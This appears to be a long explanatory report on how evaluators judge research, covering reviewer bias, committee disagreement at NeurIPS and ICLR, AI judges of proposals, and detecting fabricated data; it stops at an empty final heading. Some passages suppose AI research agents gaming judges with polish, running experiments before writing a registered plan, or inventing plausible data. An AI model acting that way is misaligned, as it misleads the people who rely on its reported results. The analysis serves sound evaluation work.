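The language a paper is written in may also matter. Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers read the same paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version higher and missed more of its planted errors.

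### Where expertise helps

Expertise seems to protect readers when it lets them see that the added material is empty, as it did for scientists reading Eriksson's equation and neuroscientists reading Weisberg's explanations. It did not protect reviewers from the influence of a famous name in Huber and colleagues' study, where those with many citations responded to Smith's and Inoua's names much as other reviewers did.

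Expertise may make readers more likely to be swayed by their prior beliefs. Doebel and Hassani (2023) asked psychological scientists and undergraduates to evaluate hypothetical studies (*Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*). Beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the scientists more than the undergraduates, yet only graduate students and faculty recognised when an experiment's results were weak. Experts know more about what can go wrong in a study, but they also have stronger opinions about what it should find. A good reviewer for a paper on a disputed question in alignment might therefore be someone who knows the method well and has never taken a side on the hypothesis.

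### When a cue carries information

Status and length can be evidence of quality, so a reader who ignored all such cues would lose information. A newspaper column reposted by Equality by Lot (2022) raises the possibility that favouring famous authors could be a reasonable short cut, because prizes are one measure of quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which articles that received longer reviews later collected more citations.

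A cue is stronger evidence of sound work the more often it appears in sound papers relative to flawed ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 papers are sound, and that 70% of the sound papers and 30% of the flawed ones have a long, careful appendix. Then 49 sound papers and nine flawed ones have the appendix, so a paper with one is 84% likely to be sound, while a paper without one is only 50% likely to be sound. If every author can produce such an appendix in a minute, and all do, a paper with an appendix is 70% likely to be sound, the same as a paper picked at random. But a reader who learned the old pattern will still put the chance at 84%.

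An appendix used to be a useful cue to correctness because careful researchers found one easier to write than careless researchers did. Language models have removed this difference for length, polish, equations, references and a confident tone, and a model trained to win approval may learn to supply whichever of these its judges reward. Other cues are still hard to fake. A record of results that other teams later confirmed takes years to build, and correctly predicting a result is hard without understanding the subject.

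An AI author's record is less helpful than a person's, though. It covers one version of a model on one kind of task, and developers replace models every few months. If all 100 papers come from the same agent, a reader might estimate from its record that about 30 are flawed, but couldn't tell which 30.

Even an informative cue, such as the author's record, may be worth hiding from the reviewers who check the methods. If the record influences a reviewer's score and the editor also considers it, it gets counted twice. It is cleaner for reviewers to judge the work without seeing the author's name and for the editor to consider the record separately.

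### Removing the cues

Hiding authors' names prevents the effects that Huber and colleagues found, at least when reviewers can't guess who wrote the paper. It probably does not make reviewers more perceptive. An early randomised trial suggested that reviewers wrote better reports when they did not know who the authors were, but two larger trials did not confirm this. Godlee's reviewers also did no better when names were hidden.

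Anonymity has to be compulsory and hard to undo if it is to hide an author's reputation. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged but did not require authors to remove their names, and found that prestigious authors were less likely to do so. Under a voluntary policy, a missing name therefore hints that the author is not famous.

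One remedy for biases about results is to judge the methods first. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the planned methods before anyone collects data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Results-free review applies the same idea to finished studies. In *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, Button, Bal and colleagues (2016) announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first assessed a manuscript without seeing its results.

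There is good reason to expect that hiding a study's results from its judges will remove favouritism. In four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* compared people who judged politically relevant research before learning its results with people who judged it afterwards. Political preferences and prior beliefs both biased the judgements of those who knew the results. Mahoney's referees who saw no results gave the methods ratings that fell between those of the other two groups.

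Only 36% of the referees who saw no results noticed the accidental mistake, about half the rate among referees who disliked the results. This may be partly because the first group didn't see a second clue in the results section, a table with 12 children. Still, people seem to check hardest when they want a study to be wrong, and withholding the results removes that motive as well as the wish for the study to be right. An evaluator could try to restore the motive to find fault by asking reviewers what they would object to if the result had gone the other way, or by giving some of them a copy with the results reversed, as Mahoney did.

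When a research agent submits a registered report, the evaluator should release the data or the computing time only after approving the plan, because an agent that can run an experiment in ten minutes can also run it first and write the plan afterwards. Someone must also read the finished paper, because a reviewer who has seen only the methods can't check whether the conclusions follow from the results.

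Standard formats could reduce the influence of length and polish, and they are more promising for papers than for reviews. Huber's reviewers answered six standard questions, and Smith's name improved the answers to all six. Goldberg and colleagues had people rate four separate criteria, and padding raised the scores on all four. Dividing a judgement into criteria evidently doesn't keep irrelevant cues out of it. A word limit and fixed headings for papers would remove some of the differences in length and polish before review.

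Journals find changes to reviewing practices difficult to test. *The present and future of peer review* notes that a randomised trial requires journals to assign submissions to different practices at random, or to be randomly assigned themselves, and that some scientists resist this. An evaluator who commissions research from agents has more freedom, and can plant errors in a study, have it rewritten in several formats, and compare how many errors reviewers find in each.

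## Adding reviewers and measuring their agreement

A single reader misses most of a paper's errors and may be influenced by its author's name or its results, so journals and conferences usually ask several people to review each submission. More reviewers help if they make different mistakes, because one can then notice what another overlooked. An experimenter can measure how much a verdict depends on who gave it by sending the same papers to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their decisions.

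### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice assigned some of its submissions to two committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the conference gave about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from 2021, with 882 papers. The 2021 reviewers and area chairs (the researchers who lead the discussion of a paper and recommend a decision) did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

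| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by luck, so their disagreement rate needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If each accepts a random 25% of papers, the probability that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is 0.25 × 0.75. The reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

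Agreement was lower among accepted papers. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted list. The 2014 figure is imprecise. Lawrence's talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* estimates that a rerun would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers, compared with 25% by chance. Rejections were more stable. In 2021, one committee accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

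The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Random choice would have produced about one. When either committee recommended a paper for a short talk, the other rejected it more than half the time. Evaluators should therefore expect much less agreement when picking the three best studies out of 100 than when discarding the worst 30.

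Some disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those decisions as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Authors knew about both copies and sometimes replied only to the more favourable reviews, which may also have caused some disagreement. They did this for 50 papers, but only two of those were eventually accepted, so this explains very few of the 203 splits.

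*From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM) describes a smaller experiment that Hannah Bast ran in 2018 with 51 submissions to an algorithms conference. The two committees' accepted lists overlapped by 58%. Nine papers received the top score from every reviewer on one committee, and the other committee rejected four of them. However, neither committee considered accepting any paper that the other had clearly rejected (one committee clearly rejected 20 papers, the other 17). The reviewers could evidently recognise weak papers, but they could not rank the strong ones consistently.

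### Agreement in other settings and in recent years

Reviewers' agreement is also low outside computer science. *A reliability-generalization study of journal peer reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), a meta-analysis, combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average was 0.34, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 1981 and 2006, in which researchers reran the review of grant applications. It presents them as evidence that funding depends on which reviewers an application happens to get.

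Nobody seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment at a large machine learning conference since 2021, although NeurIPS more than doubled in size between 2020 and 2025. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead used public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to simulate a second committee for each paper. It estimated that the two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers from 2017 to 2025. These estimates are probably a little low, because the same method gave 21.9% for 2021 with four reviewers per paper, while the real NeurIPS committees that year disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors did not withdraw.

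Individual reviewers agree much less than committees do. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the first scores two reviewers gave the same paper at ICLR 2025 correlated at only 0.15. In its model, which also covers withdrawn papers, the underlying correlation fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Many decisions therefore depend on one reviewer. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled acceptance at ICLR 2026 as a cutoff on the average score, and found that about 30% of decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer had changed their score by one level.

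Reliability depends on how much the papers differ as well as on the reviewers, so the fall in agreement up to 2025 does not mean that reviewers became more careless. Arbuzov and colleagues found that scores for the same paper were no more scattered in 2025 than in 2023, but that fewer papers stood out from the rest. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the highest correlation that any method could achieve with reviewers' average scores at 0.82 for all ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, and at 0.95 for a sample chosen to include many very good and very bad papers. If a research agent produces 100 papers of similar quality, their reviewers may agree very little even if they are as competent as any others.

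### How reliability limits validity

Suppose a committee's average score for a paper has two parts, one that any committee would give it and an error specific to this committee. If the errors are independent of one another and of the paper's merits, the correlation between two committees' scores equals the share of the variance that comes from the common part. This share is the reliability, R. One committee's scores correlate with the common part at √R, so their correlation with correctness is at most √R, and it reaches √R only if the common part measures correctness perfectly.

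At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If one committee's scores have a reliability R of 0.58, their correlation with correctness is at most √0.58, or 0.76. Averaging the scores of k committees raises the reliability to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), because their independent errors partly cancel out. For two committees, the reliability is 1.16 / 1.58 = 0.73, which raises the maximum correlation with correctness to 0.86.

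The same formula works for individual reviewers. Huang calculates that the NeurIPS 2021 result implies a reliability of 0.26 to 0.32 for a single reviewer, depending on whether each committee had four reviewers or three. The table starts from 0.30. Its last column shows the result if half of the variance that reviewers share comes from correctness and half from a common bias unrelated to it.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with correctness | Correlation if half of what they share is bias |
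|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The first few extra reviewers help the most. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that giving every ICLR 2027 paper as many reviews as papers got the year before (3.9 instead of 3.1) would take reviewers about 50 more working years. In their simulation, the extra reviews raised the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality only from 58.5% to 60.8%. They define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers have in common in their judgments, so any bias the reviewers share counts as quality.

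### Bias that reviewers share

In the last column of the table, sixteen reviewers reach a reliability of 0.87, which would look excellent in a report, but their average correlates with correctness at only 0.66. With a million reviewers the correlation would rise only to 0.71, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers. For example, if every reviewer of a finance paper could see Vernon Smith's name on it, averaging their ratings would not remove the name's favourable effect.

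Removing a shared bias can lower agreement between reviewers while raising validity. For the single reviewer in the table, if an evaluator hides whatever feature caused the bias, only correctness and individual error affect the scores. The correlation between two such reviewers then falls from 0.30 to 0.18, while each reviewer's correlation with correctness rises from 0.39 to 0.42. An evaluator who used agreement to choose between these two review procedures would therefore choose the less valid one.

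Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a review process must make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be better than consistent ones, because a good paper of an unpopular kind then has some chance of being accepted. Inconsistency also gives a flawed paper of a popular kind some chance of meeting a reviewer who objects.

Discussion can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers read one another's comments. Some of this increase may come from good replies correcting mistaken reviews. But NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the exchange with the authors, and then stayed silent or critical in private.

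Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if reviewers changed their scores in the observed pattern but learned nothing new about the papers. Agreement for 2025 rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The two real experiments gave different results. At NeurIPS 2021, discussion hardly changed the correlation between the two committees, which suggests that each committee converged on its own view. In Bast's experiment, the similarity between the committees' rankings rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after discussion. Those committees never talked to each other, so their members probably did correct some mistakes.

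For this reason, scores that reviewers gave after discussion should not be treated as independent in the square-root formula. The ceiling of 0.82 for ICLR 2025 was calculated from such scores. Using the first-round correlation of 0.15 instead gives the average of four reviewers a reliability of 0.41 and a ceiling of 0.64. The true ceiling is probably between 0.64 and 0.82, since some replies contain real information.

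Unanimity within a committee is not very reassuring either. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

Shared bias is likely to be a bigger problem with AI reviewers than with human ones. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models disagreed less often than human committees do, particularly when the models came from the same family. Similar models probably have similar blind spots, so five of them may catch few errors that one would miss. Measuring agreement can't reveal shared blind spots, but an evaluator can look for them by planting errors and checking which ones the models miss. If all five miss the same errors, the evaluator needs a different kind of reviewer.

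### Is the disagreement only about importance?

A conference can reject a sound paper for being dull, so reviewers may agree about whether a paper is correct and disagree mostly about whether it is important or new. If so, we could learn little from the figures above about an evaluator who only wants to know whether a result is true.

Some evidence supports this view. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs to look at the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. Other respondents described differences over how valuable the contribution was. Even co-authors ranked their joint papers differently about a third of the time. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and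 Gopal, 2026) cites a pilot study in which reviewers scored quality and impact separately and gave more consistent scores for quality.

But the survey also revealed cases where one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The conference eventually rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them. Area chairs stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of responses and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. They may not have been impartial about their own committee's decisions, so we can't tell from the survey how common such oversights were.

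ICLR's separate ratings of soundness and contribution are a more direct test. Bichler and Gopal estimate that reviewers agreed slightly less about soundness (0.160 in 2024 and 0.166 in 2025) than about contribution (0.193 and 0.186). The four-point scale may reduce agreement on both, especially if most papers get the same soundness rating, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers disagree only about importance.

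After correcting the 2014 scores for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They call this half subjective, but their model can't distinguish a difference of taste from an error that one reviewer noticed and another overlooked.

They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect, but the result fits Bast's finding that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. It also suggests that reviewers predict influence poorly. These correlations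 do not show how well reviewers judge soundness, because researchers can cite a mistaken paper hundreds of times.

### Collecting objections instead of averaging scores

Liu and colleagues compared the reviews that two committees wrote for 298 of the duplicated NeurIPS 2021 papers. They used a language model to split the reviews into separate claims and match those that made the same point. Only 34% of one committee's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. The overlap was 31% for concrete claims, which a reader could check against the paper, and 40% for general evaluations. A single reviewer raised about 20% of the issues found by all of a paper's reviewers combined, and four reviewers together raised 60%.

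Much of the disagreement may arise because reviewers notice different things, in which case averaging their scores wastes information. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 7 out of 10, and a fourth gives it 2 after concluding that test data leaked into the training set. The average of 5.75 suggests a mediocre paper, but either the paper is wrong or the fourth reviewer's objection is mistaken, and the evaluator should find out which.

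Pooling reviewers' objections can raise the detection rate. If every reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each major error, as in the BMJ trial's first paper, four reviewers would find 75% of the errors and eight would find 94%. Real errors differ in difficulty, so the gain will be smaller. If half of the errors had a 50% chance of being noticed and the other half an 8% chance, the average would still be 29%, but four reviewers would find 61% and eight would find 74%. After the first few reviewers, it is better to add someone with different skills, who may easily find the errors that the others usually miss.

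Adding reviewers also adds mistaken objections. Liu and colleagues had a language model check the criticisms of 101 papers, and it found that the paper itself contradicted 18% of the concrete ones. The true figure may be lower, because the model read the final versions, to which authors may have added what reviewers said was missing. In this check, claims that both committees made were right no more often than claims that only one made, so an evaluator can't reliably filter out mistaken objections by keeping only those that several reviewers raise. Each serious objection has to be checked on its merits, even if only one reviewer raised it.

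## Choosing between research proposals

A reviewer can check a finished paper's methods and numbers for errors. A proposal has no results yet, so a judge has to predict what the experiments would find and how much the answer would matter. AI systems can write proposals much faster than anyone can test them, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve the computing time.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree about proposals, and whether AI models can predict their choices. The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. The same model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI graders, with some human guidance,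 cut these to three per question, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. This left 135 proposals of a few hundred words each.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). For each question they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then the four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal across both stages.

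Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so two researchers who had talked each other into the same view didn't count as agreeing. Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence.

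It would be easy to credit the discussion with the whole rise, but agreement across all judgements was slightly lower afterwards.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion may still have improved the confident judgements, since agreement was 68% after discussion but only 57% when the team averaged the partners' original scores instead. But the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way. Talking to a partner probably also changed which judgements people felt confident about.

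An AI model classified 129 disagreements from the discussion transcripts. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A partner can correct such mistakes in minutes. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and more discussion is unlikely to settle what an experiment would find. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

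### How filtering raises agreement

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and had reported strong confidence about after discussion. Few pairs from the same question qualified, so the team also paired proposals from different questions. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. This estimate often combines one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

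Filtering raises agreement partly by dropping the hard cases. After discussion, the team could make 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question, excluding ties. Only 58 of these started from a judgement made with strong confidence, and only 18 (6%) also had a gap of two points. If researchers agreed 77% of the time on one pair in nine and 50% of the time on the rest, as they would by guessing, their overall agreement would be 53%. Keeping only that ninth would raise agreement to 77% without improving anyone's judgement.

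This selection makes sense for a benchmark, because a test with arbitrary answers can't measure anything. But an evaluator deciding which real proposals to fund can't skip the hard pairs, and should expect much less than 77% agreement on them.

Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so the labels measure agreement between experts rather than which proposal would have succeeded. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. Agreement still puts some limit on accuracy. If two researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 53% agreement means each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, and 77% agreement means about 87%. But if they share a mistaken belief about which techniques work, they could agree 77% of the time and usually be wrong.

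The researchers did share some tastes, tending to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel and less feasible. That preference may suit a fellowship meant for ambitious projects, but only the projects' results could show whether it picks successful ones.

### AI models as judges of proposals

Of the 19 models in the August 2026 paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the labels most often, 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 did just better than chance and none of the other models could be distinguished from chance. Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released in October 2025, scored 56%.

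The models scored low partly because they rewarded proposals for answering the question, although they were told to judge the ideas on their merits. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals came from different questions, but only 31% when they came from the same question and the model could see the question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. An author could therefore improve a proposal's chances with these models by echoing the question closely, which the researchers had been told to ignore.

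People also struggle to compare AI-written proposals with human ones. In a separate exercise, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split may reflect almost random choices rather than equal quality. In December 2025 the team entered two AI-written proposals in the real selection for the Fellows Program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI system had written them.

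### Ideas before and after people carry them out

In 2024, Si and two colleagues at Stanford had experts rate research ideas from people and from an AI system without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel, and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas lived up to these ratings.

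They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table gives average scores out of 10.

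| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria, but they ended up scoring lower on all of them. The final differences could be due to chance, since there were only 43 ideas, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every criterion.

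Choosing well between proposals depends on predicting which ideas will turn out best. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For the AI-generated ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so later reviewers tended to be less excited by the ideas that the first reviewers had found more exciting.

The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first group had almost entirely overlooked. Six of the AI ideas proposed evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers replaced these with automatic ones to save time and money.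 Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

The later scores are still opinions, and a reviewer who likes positive results may be too generous to a project that has them. The ideas were also all about new ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the gap between human and AI ideas may have changed. The weak correlations are more likely to persist, because they reflect how little human reviewers could tell from a plan.

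### Predicting which idea performs better

A benchmark score is a more reliable ground truth than a second set of reviews. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two competing ideas to a judge, such as two methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on a given set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. The team still expected that language models could beat human experts at this task with the right preparation, because they can learn from far more papers than a person can read.

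*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models for the same task on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Leaderboards mostly contain methods that somebody thought worth publishing, so the training data includes few outright failures. The models may therefore be less reliable for an evaluator who receives many bad proposals.

Models do much better when they can see results along the way. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The best human expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

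Sherburn's result does not contradict *TASTE*, in which Baig and colleagues tested earlier models, gave them no feedback and asked them which proposal researchers preferred. Sherburn's tasks had measurable goals. But his result shows that a model's poor agreement with experts on research proposals is weak evidence that it would choose experiments badly in practice.

### Rejecting unsound plans

A judge who can't predict which proposal will succeed might still recognise one whose experiments couldn't answer its question. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this. They took papers submitted to ICLR and used a language model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. They labelled a proposal sound if the paper's average soundness score from reviewers was at least 3, and unsound if it was 2 or lower. They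 dropped papers with scores in between and those whose reviewers disagreed strongly, which left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

Twelve models approved, on average, 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. Approval was therefore weak evidence that a proposal was sound. About 42% of all the proposals were unsound, and at these approval rates, 37% of the approved ones would be too.

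When told to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved 20% of the unsound proposals and only 36% of the sound ones. The unsound share of approved proposals would fall to 28%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The stricter instructions might be worthwhile if experiments are expensive and sound proposals are plentiful, but they would be a poor choice if sound proposals are rare.

The labels are a weak ground truth. ICLR reviewers agree little about soundness, although selecting papers whose reviewers gave similar scores helps. A more serious problem is that the reviewers had read the whole paper. They may have marked it down for careless execution, disappointing results or bad writing, which a judge could not see in the proposal. To address this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models still approved 65%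 of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so it is unknown how often a second researcher would have agreed.

Planting flaws in proposals avoids much of this difficulty. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An AI judge may therefore help remove proposals with blatant mismatches between experiment and hypothesis, even if it can't find subtler flaws.

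### Recording predictions and funding small trials

An evaluator can find out how far to trust a group of judges by recording their ratings before work starts and comparing them with the results. A specific prediction, such as a 70% chance that a method will beat the standard one by five points, is easier to score than a 4 out of 5 for quality. The evaluator should also fund some low-rated proposals at random, because otherwise nobody learns whether they would have done as well as the favourites.

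An evaluator needs about 85 pairs of proposals with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who picks the better proposal 65% of the time from one who guesses. Si and colleagues' 43 projects took people over 4,400 hours. Research agents could make it practical to collect enough outcomes, but someone would have to check their code, because a bad implementation can make a good idea fail.

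Small trials can also replace some of the rating. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals would work, that the ratings are no better than chance, and that there is money for 20 full projects. Funding the 20 top-rated proposals would produce about four successes. If a small trial costs a twentieth as much as a full project, testing all 100 proposals would cost as much as five full projects. If 80% of the proposals that would work pass the trial, along with 30% of the rest, 40 would pass, and 16 of those would work. Spending the remaining money on 15 of the 40 would produce about six successes.

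The trial should test whatever the judges disagree about. If one expects a technique to generalise and another doesn't, a quick experiment on a second dataset is more useful than another hour of discussion. But small trials favour ideas that produce measurable results quickly, and much conceptual alignment research produces none. For those proposals, an evaluator has little besides expert opinion, and should collect it before the experts talk to one another so that their disagreements remain visible.

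## Spotting fabricated data and papers

A reviewer who checks a paper's reasoning normally assumes that its authors ran the study they describe. But an author may invent the data for a study that otherwise looks normal, or write an entire paper with no research behind it. Researchers may also do real work and describe it wrongly, for example by reporting the result of one experiment as the result of another. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) call this misattribution in *Beyond fabrication*, and argue that it calls for better record-keeping, while deliberate invention calls for detection and punishment.

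### Why invented data can look real

A paper usually summarizes its data rather than including them. Suppose an author claims that a training method makes models more honest, but simulated the test scores with the improvement built in. The averages, standard deviations and p-values will all agree with one another, because the author did calculate them from a file of numbers. An honest team that got the same scores could have written the same paper word for word, so even careful reading would not distinguish the two.

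*Just Post It*, a paper on academic misconduct, argues that fabricating data undetectably is difficult, partly because it takes a good understanding of the phenomenon. In reaction-time experiments, for example, responses that are slower on average are usually also more variable, and someone who invents the averages and the spreads separately may get this relationship wrong. Language models are trained on text describing many such regularities and can write simulations quickly, so data invented by an AI system may not have the flaws that often give away people who make up numbers by hand.

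### Hoaxes and nonsense papers

In 2013 John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, sent a deliberately flawed fake paper to 304 open-access journals. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), when *Science* went to press 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted it.

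Bohannon agreed that the lack of a control group was a limitation. He did not send the paper to traditional subscription journals, so the results can't show that open-access journals were any worse. Without a sound paper for comparison, we also can't tell how many of the 98 rejections came from someone noticing the flaws. An acceptance doesn't mean that a reviewer believed the paper either, since some journals may have accepted it without sending it to a reviewer. The hoax is therefore better evidence of how many journals failed to check submissions than of how well reviewers can detect a fake.

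The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* reports that a screening project found more than 280 published papers written entirely by SCIgen, a program MIT students made nearly 20 years earlier to generate gibberish. The project also found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five "tortured phrases", the odd substitutes that paraphrasing software uses for standard terms. The Scientist's *Detection or Deception* gives the example of "bosom disease" for breast cancer. Anyone in the field would notice such a phrase, so probably nobody read most of these papers carefully before publication.

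Software can find these papers because SCIgen follows templates and paraphrasing programs choose strange words. But according to The Scientist, misconduct had already begun to change by the time researchers built the detectors. A current language model would use the standard term "breast cancer" instead of a strange substitute.

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Gao and colleagues gave reviewers a mix of real abstracts from medical journals and abstracts that ChatGPT had written from a title and a journal's name. The reviewers identified 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated ones. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because models write much better today. For example, nobody spotted the two AI-written proposals in the selection for Anthropic's Fellows Program.

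Recognising AI-written text would not be enough to identify fabricated research. Reviewers who recognised ChatGPT's style in its abstracts had also spotted a fabrication, because ChatGPT had no data and invented every result. But a research agent's paper may be entirely AI-written and still report its experiments accurately.

### The MIT paper on AI and scientific discovery

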